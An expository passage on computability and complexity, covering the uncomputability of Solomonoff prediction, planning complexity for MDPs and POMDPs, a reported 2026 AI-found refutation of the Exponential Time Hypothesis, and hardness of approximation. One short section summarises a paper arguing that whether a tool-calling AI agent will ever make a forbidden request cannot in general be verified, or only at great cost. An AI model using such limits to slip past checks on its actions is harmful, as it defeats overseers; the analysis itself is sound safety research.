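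Solomonoff's own remedy was to rescale at every step. The normalized prior M_norm keeps the ratio between the two continuations and makes them add up to 1, so the predictions become 5/6 and 1/6. A different remedy is to remove all programs with finite output from the beginning. The result is called the measure mixture:

$$\overline{M}(x) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \sum_{|y|=n} M(xy).$$

The sum runs over all ways of continuing x by n more bits. A program that prints only 50 bits contributes nothing once x and its continuation are longer than that, so in the limit only programs that print forever remain. The two remedies can give different predictions. Suppose the 5-bit program that prints 01010 prints nothing more. M_norm includes it when predicting the fifth bit and gives 5/6, but the measure mixture excludes it and gives 4/5.

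The measure mixture also needs rescaling, because the total weight of the programs that print forever is less than 1. Dividing by that total once is enough. The table gives Leike and Hutter's classification of all four versions. The symbols show how hard it is to compare a value with a given fraction. Δ₃ contains the problems that a program can solve with an oracle for Σ₂ questions.

| Prior | Plain: probability of a string | Conditional: probability of a continuation |
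|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable, not computable (Σ₁, not Δ₁) | Limit-computable, not semicomputable from either side (Δ₂, neither Σ₁ nor Π₁) |
| M_norm | Limit-computable, not semicomputable from either side (Δ₂, neither Σ₁ nor Π₁) | The same |
| Measure mixture | Not limit-computable (Π₂, not Δ₂) | Not limit-computable (Δ₃, neither Σ₂ nor Π₂) |
| Normalized measure mixture | Not limit-computable (Δ₃, neither Σ₂ nor Π₂) | The same |

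Moving from the plain value to the conditional one has the same effect for the measure mixture as for M, but one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. The conditional value is again a ratio of two one-sided quantities, and is not itself one-sided.

Removing the silent programs is hard because we would have to identify them. Whether a program prints forever is a Π₂ question, and it is the one about circle-free machines that Turing started with. In the formula for the measure mixture, the sums fall as n grows, but we can approximate each sum only from below. Computing the mixture therefore requires taking one limit inside another, which an ordinary computation cannot do.

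A quantity defined with nested limits may still be computable by a simpler method, so Leike and Hutter construct a special universal machine to rule one out. For each n, the machine has an extra program whose code is n + 1 ones followed by a zero. This program prints its own code, then runs the nth ordinary program on each input in turn and prints another 0 each time it halts. It therefore prints forever if and only if the nth program halts on every input. All the machine's other programs come in pairs of equal length, with one printing 0 wherever its partner prints 1.

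The paired programs contribute equally to the measure mixture's values for the string 1…10 and its mirror image 0…01. The extra program adds 2^(−(n+2)) to the first value if it prints forever and nothing if it doesn't. If both values were limit-computable, our estimates of their difference would eventually stay above half that amount in the first case and below it in the second. This would give us a procedure whose guesses about whether the nth program halts on every input eventually settle on the correct answer for every n, but no such procedure exists.

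This proof covers specially built universal machines. Leike and Hutter expect the result to hold for every universal machine but left the question open. In any case, there is little reason to accept the higher level of uncomputability. M_norm is limit-computable, its probabilities add up to 1, and it keeps M's guarantees because it is never smaller than M. AIXI has to predict before it can choose an action, so it starts from the right-hand column.

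### Complexity from above

Kolmogorov complexity K is upper semicomputable, whereas M is lower semicomputable. Every file compressor provides an upper bound on K, but any computable function f that satisfies f(x) ≤ K(x) for every string x is bounded above by a constant.

To prove this, suppose instead that f takes arbitrarily large values. For any number m, we can write a program that goes through all strings in order, computes f for each, and prints the first string x with f(x) ≥ m. The program consists of a fixed part of some c bits and the number m, which takes about 2 log₂ m bits if we write it so that the machine can tell where it ends. Since this program prints x,

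$$m \le f(x) \le K(x) \le c + 2\log_2 m.$$

This is false for large m. If c is 1,000 and m is 2,000, a program of about 1,022 bits prints a string that supposedly needs at least 2,000 bits. So f must be bounded.

K is unbounded, because there are only finitely many programs of any given length, and so K cannot be computable. The theorem also rules out modest computable lower bounds, such as one guaranteed to be at least the logarithm of K.

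This is strange because high complexity is so common. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits have a complexity below n − 10. A million coin tosses will almost certainly produce a string with a complexity of at least 999,990. Yet a program that never certifies a false lower bound on complexity cannot certify one much greater than its own length. The same limit applies to a program that searches for mathematical proofs that a string is complex.

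### Whether a limit-computable ideal can guide anyone

Solomonoff never thought that uncomputability counted against his theory. Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, calls it "of a very benign kind" and even desirable. Any computable method fails on some computable sequence, so a method that finds every regularity has to be uncomputable. In return we get a remarkable error bound. If a source of data has complexity k, the squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones, added up over the whole infinite sequence, have an expected total of at most

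$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,k \approx 0.35\,k.$$

If a 100-bit program can describe the source, the total expected squared error of Solomonoff's predictor M is at most about 35. M's predictions are therefore off by 0.1 or more at most about 3,500 times on average, however long the sequence is.

In practice, Solomonoff would search for good models until time ran out, then predict with the ones he had found. He conceded that no useful bound exists on the distance between such an approximation and M, but argued that forecasters rarely need one. In his view, they need to know how well the approximation will do on future data, and they can estimate that with standard techniques such as cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from its construction. This is sensible advice, but cross-validation works just as well for predictors unrelated to M, so confidence based on it doesn't depend on M's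 own guarantee.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, raises a different objection, that M depends on the choice of universal machine. After ten zeros, a version built on a natural machine may predict another zero, while one built on a contrived machine predicts a one. Defenders usually reply that, with enough data, all versions almost surely converge. They answer the objection that M is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that the second reply undermines the first, because the approximations need not converge to one another.

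Putnam's argument implies that every computable distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different distributions may exclude different sequences. Two computable predictors can therefore disagree forever, however much data they share. One example is Laplace's rule and a mixture that gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to the hypothesis that the data are 010101… forever. On alternating data, Laplace's rule keeps the probability of the next bit near one half, while the mixture's prediction approaches certainty. The mixture itself assigns a probability of at least one half to this disagreement.

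If we admitted only approximations that exclude the same sequences, all of them would exclude some computable pattern in advance, which M was meant to avoid. Neth also considers the defence that M is what someone really believes and the approximations are only tools for calculation. He grants that this would work if anyone could have an uncomputable prior, but he doubts that a physical agent can. He admits that what it takes to have a particular prior is a hard question.

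Sterkenburg reaches a similar conclusion by asking how someone would use a limit-computable predictor. Because data keep arriving, they must decide in each round when to stop refining the estimate and issue a prediction. If they decide by a computable rule, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it. If the rule is not computable, the claim that M is within practical reach was false. M also can't be defended as the best limit-computable predictor, because that class has no best member. With a halting oracle, we can construct a diagonal sequence for any predictor in the class, and the sequence is itself limit-computable.

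He adds that telling someone to approximate M gives them little guidance, because for any computable predictor we can design a universal machine and a time limit under which it counts as an approximation of M. Choosing between approximations then requires reasons for preferring some patterns to others, which M was supposed to make unnecessary.

I think the critics have the stronger case for anyone building a predictor. Leike and Hutter's requirement that an ideal be limit-computable is reasonable as a minimum, but meeting it doesn't ensure that the ideal's guarantees hold at any finite stage. The error bound is a theorem about M, so time-limited versions of M need separate theorems.

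A weaker guarantee does survive. Take a list of computable predictors that a program can generate, give each a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and predict with the weighted mixture, updating the weights as data arrive. If the weights are computable too, so is the mixture. Score each predictor by its logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, summed over all bits. As Sterkenburg shows for mixtures in general, the mixture's total loss on any sequence exceeds that of the ith predictor by at most

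$$-\log_2 w_i$$

bits, where wᵢ is that predictor's starting weight. With a thousand predictors of equal weight, the mixture never falls more than 10 bits behind the best of them, and this holds whether or not the data come from a computable source.

Putnam's construction still produces a sequence on which this mixture loses at least one bit per symbol, which is no better than coin-flipping. The bound also applies to that sequence, so after a million symbols every one of the thousand predictors has lost at least 999,990 bits, at most 10 fewer than coin-flipping would lose.

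## 1971 to 2026: planning that is computable but takes too long

Mixing a thousand predictors takes little longer than running all of them, so mixing is fast as well as computable. Many other computable problems have no known fast procedure. In the 1960s Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed polynomial running time as the standard for a fast algorithm. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, an algorithm that needs n³ steps handles an input of size 100 in a thousandth of a second, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 40 trillion years.

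### Finding a solution and checking one

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that algorithms can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, a delivery company might want to know whether some round trip of at most 500 kilometres visits all its customers. Such a route is itself the proof, because anyone can check the stops and add up the distances. If no such route exists, there may be no short proof that the answer is "no". Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that solves a problem in polynomial time can confirm a "yes" without being given a proof.

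Much of the theory concerns one NP problem, 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses, each with at most three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, and Levin published a similar result in 1973. The reduction uses variables for the contents of each tape cell of a machine that checks proofs, at each step, and clauses that force every step to follow the machine's rules. A satisfying assignment is a record of a successful check. Unlike reductions between uncomputable problems, this one must run in polynomial time, because a slower reduction could solve the problem itself.

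A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that 21 well-known problems, many of them from scheduling and network design, are NP-complete.

### Planning as a game

If the world is predictable and the plan is short, the plan itself is the proof that it works. A plan for dealing with an opponent may not be short, because it needs a reply to everything the opponent might do. Logicians express such problems as formulas with alternating quantifiers:

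$$\exists x\,\forall y\,\exists z:\ (x\lor y)\land(\lnot y\lor z)\land(y\lor\lnot z)$$

In words, there is a value of x such that, for every value of y, there is a value of z that makes all three clauses true. This can be played as a game in which the first player sets x, the opponent sets y, and the first player then sets z and wins if every clause is true. The first player can always win by making x true and then giving z the same value as y. If the first player had to set z before seeing y, the opponent could win by giving y the opposite value. If the opponent makes 50 moves with two options each, a full strategy has to cover about 10¹⁵ lines of play.

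An algorithm can find out who wins by trying every line of play in turn. This takes exponential time but little memory, because the algorithm stores only the current line and the result so far at each move. PSPACE is the class of problems that algorithms can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, since an algorithm can check every possible proof in turn, reusing the same memory.

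Deciding whether a quantified formula is true is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning that it belongs to PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE reduces to it in polynomial time. It is this hard because alternating quantifiers can describe a very long computation in a short formula. A machine gets from configuration A to configuration B in 2ᵏ steps if there exists a halfway configuration C such that, for each half of the run, the machine covers that half in 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. Each halving adds one "there exists" and one "for all", so about a thousand of each are enough to describe a run of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

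A planner may face chance instead of an opponent. A plan that has to succeed with certainty must work for every outcome with nonzero probability, just as a winning strategy must work against every move. If the plan only has to succeed with a probability above some threshold, it must work for a large enough share of outcomes. Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1985 that such "games against nature" are PSPACE-complete too.

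### What the agent can see

The usual model of planning under chance is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a table that gives the reward and the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) considered three versions: one with a finite number of steps, one with unlimited steps where later rewards count for less, and one with unlimited steps where only the long-run average reward matters.

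All three problems are in P. For a finite number of steps, the algorithm works backwards. It finds the best action in each state with one step left, uses the resulting values to do the same with two steps left, and so on. With 1,000 states, four actions and 100 steps, this takes at most 400 million multiplications, or about a second on a laptop. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that the three problems are among the hardest in P, so highly parallel algorithms most likely can't solve them very quickly, though they can when chance plays no part.

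In a POMDP, the agent receives observations that may not reveal the state, so its best action can depend on everything it has seen. With two possible observations at each step, there are 2¹⁰⁰ observation histories after 100 steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning in a POMDP for a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if there are fewer steps than states.

Turning the formula above into a world shows why. At the start, one of the three clauses is selected at random, and the agent doesn't learn which. The agent sets x, sees y set at random, and then sets z. It succeeds if the selected clause is true. Since any clause might be the selected one, the agent can be certain of success only if it makes all three true whatever value y takes, which requires a winning strategy for the game. The state consists of the selected clause, the variable whose turn it is, and whether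 the clause is already true, so the number of states is only about twice the number of clauses times the number of variables.

This world is hard because the selected clause is hidden. Suppose the only clauses are "x is true" and "x is false". An agent that can see the selected clause always succeeds, while an agent that can't see it succeeds half the time. Leike and Hutter point out that deciding whether some policy beats a given value remains PSPACE-complete even if actions only gather information about the hidden state and never change it.

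### Short descriptions of large worlds

These results measure difficulty relative to the size of a table that lists every state. A world with 30 on-off switches has more than a billion states, so nobody writes out such a table for it. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* describes the usual alternative, in which a designer lists the variables that make up a state and the preconditions and effects of each action. This makes the input much smaller but doesn't necessarily shrink the plan.

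Suppose an agent faces a row of 30 switches, all off. It can flip the first switch at any time, but it can flip any other switch only when the one just before it is on and all earlier ones are off. To end with only the last switch on, the agent needs 2³⁰ − 1 flips, or 1,073,741,823. Each additional switch adds only one rule to the description but roughly doubles the length of the plan.

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete for descriptions of this kind, with no randomness and a known starting state, even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. The problem is in PSPACE because the halving idea lets a program search for a plan without storing it. Bylander also found easier cases, such as when actions can only make facts true and their preconditions require only that certain facts be true. An algorithm can then keep performing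 every available action until nothing changes, and if the goal is still not true, no plan exists.

Planning is provably intractable when actions have random outcomes and the world is given by a short description, even if the planner can see the world's full state. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that deciding whether a good enough plan exists is then complete for EXP, the class of problems that algorithms can solve in exponential time. If the plan may take only polynomially many steps, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. *Complexity of Conditional Planning* notes that EXP is known to be larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for an EXP-complete problem, whereas nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P.

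### When the plan can go on forever

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that planning with hidden states can be uncomputable. No algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The same holds for infinite-horizon POMDPs, whether the agent maximizes total, discounted total or average reward, or tries to avoid certain states. They published a fuller journal version in 2003.

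Even when the world has only finitely many states, the probabilities of those states can encode an unlimited computation. Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and the agent sees nothing. Action 0 moves the world to A with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Action 1 does the same with B. If p is the probability of being in B, action 0 changes p to p/2 and action 1 changes it to p/2 + 1/2. Starting in A, the sequence 1, 1, 0 changes p to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary. The digits after the point record the whole sequence, latest action first, and p can record a sequence of any length this way.

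One proof of undecidability uses this memory to encode a puzzle in which each tile has one string on its top half and another on its bottom half. The goal is to line up tiles, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom rows read the same. Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether this is possible. In the corresponding world, each action adds a tile, two probabilities encode the two rows, and the chance of success reaches the threshold only if the rows match. The threshold problem is undecidable even for a blind agent in a world with seven states and five actions, where only the starting probabilities vary.

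Discounting makes a difference that the word "undecidable" can obscure. Let each reward be between 0 and 1, and let each step's reward count 0.9 times as much as the one before. Everything after the first N steps is then worth at most

$$\frac{0.9^{N}}{1-0.9} = 10\cdot 0.9^{N}.$$

For N = 66 this is less than 0.01, so solving the 66-step problem gives the optimal value to within 0.01. A larger N gives any precision we want, so the value is computable. But no algorithm can decide in every case whether the value exceeds a threshold, because it may equal the threshold exactly. Without discounting, no N guarantees a given precision, and even some approximate versions of the problem are undecidable.

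Limits on time and memory make such problems decidable again, but solving them may still take too long. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) studies AI agents that repeatedly read their context, call a software tool and add the result to the context. With unlimited resources, no algorithm can decide whether an agent will ever make a request from a forbidden class. Suppose instead that tools have a time limit, the context keeps only its L latest entries, and each result is a number from 0 to B. A deterministic agent must then eventually stop or repeat a context. Simulating it until that point shows whether it ever makes a forbidden request, provided an algorithm can recognize such requests.

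But the simulation may be very long. A verifier that can only test how the agent responds to different contexts may need at least (B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1 tests, which is more than ten billion when L is 10 and B is 9. Reading the agent's code doesn't avoid the problem in general, because the question is PSPACE-complete even for one fixed agent that Franco and Gershenson construct. They built that agent to imitate an arbitrary memory-limited computation, so the result doesn't imply that every useful agent is this hard to verify.

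### One robot in several grades

A robot that delivers parcels in an office building can face any of these problems. According to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, the difficulty depends partly on observability, how the problem is described and the type of policy. The rows of the table differ in the first two of these factors, and in the horizon and the number of robots. In each row the task is to decide whether a good enough plan exists.

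| The robot's situation | Horizon | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It has a table of all states and always knows the current one | Finite, or unlimited with discounted or average reward | P-complete |
| It has the table but can't see the whole state | No more steps than states | PSPACE-complete |
| Two robots with separate observations have to cooperate | Fewer steps than states | At least as hard as every problem in NEXP; provably intractable |
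| It has a short list of actions and effects, with no chance | Unlimited | PSPACE-complete |
| It has a short description, with chance, and sees the whole state | Unlimited | EXP-complete; provably intractable |
| It has the table but can't see the whole state | Unlimited | Undecidable |

NEXP is the version of NP with exponentially long proofs and exponential time to check them. An engineer may move a problem from one row to another without noticing. Removing a sensor can turn a P-complete problem into a PSPACE-complete one, and removing the deadline as well can make it undecidable.

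### What is proved and what is assumed

The classes contain one another:

$$\mathrm{P}\subseteq\mathrm{NP}\subseteq\mathrm{PSPACE}\subseteq\mathrm{EXP}.$$

Since P and EXP differ, at least one of the three steps must lead to a larger class, but nobody has proved which. P ≠ NP and P ≠ PSPACE both remain open. A problem can be proved PSPACE-complete without assuming either, but concluding that it has no polynomial-time algorithm requires assuming P ≠ PSPACE. That is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP, which implies it.

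The evidence for both is that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for any of thousands of complete problems. Proving them directly is much harder. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes strong lower bounds for general computation as far beyond current techniques, which is why theorists often study weaker types of circuit and have relied heavily on hypotheses.

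### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would rule out polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT, but it wouldn't establish how slow the best algorithm must be. Trying every assignment to n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. A branching algorithm from 1985 reduced this to about φⁿ, where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio (John D. Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). For 100 variables, that is more than a billion times fewer steps, but the growth is still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that exponential growth is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps.

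Researchers have used ETH to derive far more precise lower bounds than P ≠ NP gives. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula into a network of about the same size, a sufficiently fast algorithm for the network problem would solve 3-SAT fast enough to disprove ETH. At least hundreds of papers contain such bounds.

AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and that the company verified it the next day with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, also with a Lean version. An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm without human input, also on 16 October.

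Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula, which is more than 3-SAT requires. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, their running time is

$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n\,/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The exponent is n multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero. For any ε > 0, the exponent is therefore less than εn once n is large enough, which is what ETH ruled out. The running time is still far above any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open.

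The refutation removes the support for every lower bound that rested on ETH. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov, who works on exact algorithms, expected about 50 of his own papers to be affected. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the refutation also leads to faster algorithms for some problems, including finding a large set of network nodes with no links between them. The paper finds no such speedup for several problems in which the chosen nodes must form one connected piece. Expressing connectedness in clauses takes on the order of n log n variables, and the extra log n factor outweighs the saving.

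NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness still hold, as do all the planning results above, because the reductions behind them don't depend on assumptions about exponents. Many of the finer bounds also survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues replace ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power of n^(1−ε) steps for any ε > 0, which rules out exponents such as n^0.99. The new algorithms don't save a fixed power of n, so they don't contradict it. For finding a round trip through every node of a planar network, for example, ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √n, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out n^0.49.

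The algorithms make no practical difference yet. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (27 October), Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before its algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The version in the main text tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2 to the power of 10¹⁰ variables. A faster version in an appendix still uses exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

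The running time helps explain the slow start. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, the factor that multiplies n is about 0.97 for a million variables. It falls to about 0.05 only when n is around 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹. Later versions may have much lower thresholds, but a theorem about sufficiently large inputs doesn't guarantee that such inputs will arise in practice.

### Worst cases and typical cases

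In practice, solving a problem can also take much less computation than its grade suggests. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. The general problem is NP-hard, and there are far too many possible tours to try them all. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of length 855,597. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units too long. In May 2004 they raised the lower bound to 855,597, which proved that his tour was optimal. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

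NP-hardness describes the worst case, but the researchers needed an answer for only one input. Sweden's roads also have structure that a worst-case input can lack. For instance, a good tour usually visits nearby places one after another, so a program can ignore most connections at first and check later that none of them would have given a shorter tour. Programs for satisfiability likewise routinely solve formulas with millions of variables from chip design, yet fail on some much smaller ones.

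A problem's grade of difficulty is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular input will take. It is more useful for judging guarantees that cover every input. If planning in some class of worlds is PSPACE-complete, a company that guarantees the best plan within a fixed polynomial time for every world in the class is either mistaken or has found a way to show that P = PSPACE, which would be a major discovery in mathematics. A company that reports good results on last year's deliveries may well be right, but it may not get the same results on next year's.

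### Making planning manageable

One response to intractability is to restrict the worlds considered. Adding sensors until the robot can always tell which state it is in moves planning from PSPACE-complete to P, provided that the table of states is small enough to write down. Changing the criterion for success can also help. *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014) proves that an algorithm can decide whether an ordinary POMDP has a policy that is sure to reach a goal. When success must be certain, it matters only which states are possible, not how probable each one is. A world with ten states has infinitely many probability distributions over those states, but only 1,023 non-empty sets of possible states.

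The designer can also restrict the plans. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers finite-horizon POMDPs in which the policy must have a short description. This restriction lowers the problem's complexity from PSPACE-complete to NP^PP-complete (NP^PP is a class between NP and PSPACE) without making it tractable. An algorithm can guess a small policy, but computing its expected reward is still hard because there may be exponentially many possible histories. The best small policy may also be worse than the best policy overall.

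Planning over a shorter horizon is often easier. With four actions and two observations, each step can go eight ways, so a ten-step plan involves about a billion histories and a 66-step plan about 4 × 10⁵⁹. A robot can plan ten steps ahead, take one, and plan again. But if each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, the steps after the tenth account for up to 35 per cent of the total possible value, so the robot may miss a worthwhile long detour.

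Sometimes only a small part of the problem causes the exponential growth. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, gives the example of choosing k nodes of a network so that every link has at least one chosen end. An algorithm can take any link that has no chosen end yet and try both ends. It stops after k choices, so it explores at most 2ᵏ branches, with a polynomial amount of work in each. With 1,000 nodes and k = 20, that is about a million branches, compared with about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20 nodes.

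The same approach works for some planning problems with hidden information. Suppose a robot has a complete map except that it doesn't know which doors are locked, and it finds out by trying them. For each door, the robot knows it is locked, knows it is open, or doesn't know. If we make this knowledge part of the state, nothing in the state is hidden. With 1,000 positions and five uncertain doors, there are 1,000 × 3⁵ = 243,000 states, and the algorithm for fully observed planning handles them easily. But with 40 uncertain doors, there would be about 10²² states.

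A small parameter does not always make a problem tractable. Finding k nodes that are all linked to one another in a network of n nodes takes on the order of nᵏ steps by direct search, and theorists believe that no algorithm can confine the exponential growth to k. This belief is the assumption FPT ≠ W[1] in Molter's title. It remains open after the refutation of ETH, and Molter uses it to recover many of the lower bounds that ETH once supported.

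When none of these restrictions fits, designers use search methods that are fast on typical inputs. Many planning programs, for example, estimate the distance to the goal by solving a simplified problem in which actions never make a fact false. A plan for the simplified problem is easy to find, and the program uses its length to choose which action to try first in the original problem. In the worst case, the estimate is useless and the program searches an exponential number of states.

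Such a method can still produce a useful guarantee for a single input, as the Swedish tour shows. The researchers could have stopped at any time after June 2003 with a tour provably within 0.01 per cent of the best, which for a delivery company is as good as optimal. Eurasia Review recommends that routing programs always report a proven gap of this kind, or state that they don't have one.

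## 1992 to 2026: problems whose approximate answers are also hard

In the 1970s, researchers could reasonably hope that fast algorithms would generally find nearly best answers to NP-hard optimization problems, even where the best answer was out of reach. They found such algorithms for some problems. For many others they found none, and couldn't prove that none existed until a theorem about checking proofs appeared in 1992.

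### How close is close

For a maximization problem, the *approximation ratio* of an algorithm is the fraction of the best value that it guarantees on every input. If the best solution is worth 1,000, an algorithm with ratio 0.9 returns one worth at least 900. For a minimization problem the ratio is at least 1, so an algorithm with ratio 1.5 returns a solution whose value is at most 1.5 times the minimum. These ratios limit the multiplicative error, while an additive guarantee limits the difference from the best value, for example to five units.

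A problem can be easy to approximate in one sense and hard in the other. Suppose a van has a weight limit and the task is to choose the most valuable load from 100 parcels, each worth a whole number of pounds. This is an example of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A fast algorithm that always came within £500 of the best load could be used to solve the problem exactly. We would first multiply every value by 1,001, so that any two different totals were at least £1,001 apart. A load within £500 of the best would then have to be the best.

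A small multiplicative error, on the other hand, is easy to achieve. Suppose the most valuable parcel is worth £10,000 and every parcel fits in the van on its own, so the best load is worth at least £10,000. Even if the values of the 100 parcels are given in fractions of a penny, rounding each value down to a whole pound loses less than £100 in total, which is less than 1 per cent of the best load. The rounded totals are at most a million. An algorithm can consider the parcels one at a time and record the lightest set that reaches each total, which takes about 100 million steps. In general, achieving an error of ε with n parcels takes about n³/ε steps.

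The ratio also depends on how we state the objective. Suppose a museum wants a guard at one or both ends of every corridor, using as few guards as possible. A simple algorithm picks any unguarded corridor, posts guards at both ends, and repeats. Every solution needs at least one guard for each corridor picked, so the algorithm uses at most twice the minimum. If there are 1,000 junctions and the minimum is 490 guards, it may use 980. If the museum instead wants to keep as many junctions as possible free of guards, the same answer leaves 20 free where 510 were possible, less than 4 per cent of the best.

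### Reductions that leave a gap

An ordinary reduction to an optimization problem may give "yes" and "no" cases optimal values that differ only slightly. To show that approximation is hard, we need a *gap-producing reduction*, which makes those values differ so much that a rough estimate is enough to tell the cases apart.

Sartaj Sahni and Teofilo Gonzalez published a simple proof in 1976 that even approximating the shortest tour can be NP-hard. It relies on the fact that deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every node once, using only its links, is NP-hard. Take a network with 100 nodes and set the distance between two nodes to 1 if they are linked and to 1,000 if they aren't. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour has length 100. Otherwise every tour has at least one leg of 1,000, so its length is at least 1,099. An algorithm that always finds a tour at most 10 times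 as long as the shortest would return one of at most 1,000 whenever the round trip exists, so its result would show whether there is one. Replacing 1,000 with a larger distance extends the proof to any larger fixed ratio.

In this reduction, two nodes may be 1,000 apart while a detour through a third has length 2, which would not occur on a map. If detours are never shorter than direct routes, Nicos Christofides's 1976 algorithm guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

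For 3-SAT, the known reductions produced no useful gap. In Cook's reduction, a satisfying assignment is a record of a machine successfully checking a proof. If there is no valid proof, a record can still break the machine's rules at just one step, which makes only a few clauses false, perhaps three in a million. An algorithm guaranteed to satisfy 99 per cent of the clauses would therefore not be enough to determine whether the formula was satisfiable.

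### Proofs that a few random bits can check

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem of 1992 supplied the missing gap. Problems in NP are defined by short proofs, such as a delivery route or a satisfying assignment. Anyone who has such a proof can rewrite it in a longer format that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, and any supposed proof of a false statement fails with probability at least one half.

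In an ordinary proof, a single wrong line can be hard to find. The new format uses error-correcting codes to spread each piece of information over many places, so a false proof must contain errors in a large share of them. Nine researchers, including Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and Madhu Sudan, shared the 2001 Gödel Prize for this work (Sarkar 2022, *Unique Games*). Irit Dinur won it in 2019 for a simpler proof.

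The gap comes from listing every test that the checker might make. There are only polynomially many, because the checker tosses few coins. Each test is a rule about a few bits, and writing a proof means choosing the bits to satisfy as many rules as possible. For a true statement, some choice satisfies all the rules, and for a false one, no choice satisfies more than half. Translating the rules into three-literal clauses narrows the gap but doesn't close it. So for some constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a fraction ε of the clauses false.

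In 1997 Johan Håstad found the largest possible gap. Suppose a formula has 800 clauses, each with three different variables. An assignment chosen by coin tosses makes a clause false only if all three of its literals are false, which has probability 1/8, so it satisfies 700 clauses on average. We can guarantee at least 700 by setting the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that gives the higher average if coin tosses set the rest. David Johnson published a fast algorithm with this guarantee in 1974.

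Håstad proved that no fast algorithm can do noticeably better unless P = NP. For any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses. So even for fully satisfiable formulas, it is NP-hard to guarantee an assignment that satisfies 89 per cent of the clauses, or 712 out of 800.

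Håstad also studied systems of equations that each require the sum of three bits to be even or odd. A random assignment satisfies half of them on average. If some assignment satisfies all the equations, Gaussian elimination finds it quickly. But if the best assignment satisfies only 99 per cent, elimination no longer works, and finding an assignment that satisfies noticeably more than half is NP-hard.

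### Hard to count, easy to estimate

Some problems that are even harder to solve exactly have good approximations. A *perfect matching* divides the nodes of a network into linked pairs, as when 20 tennis players, some of whom refuse to play each other, pair up for ten matches. Edmonds found a fast algorithm for producing one perfect matching. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting all the perfect matchings in a network is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

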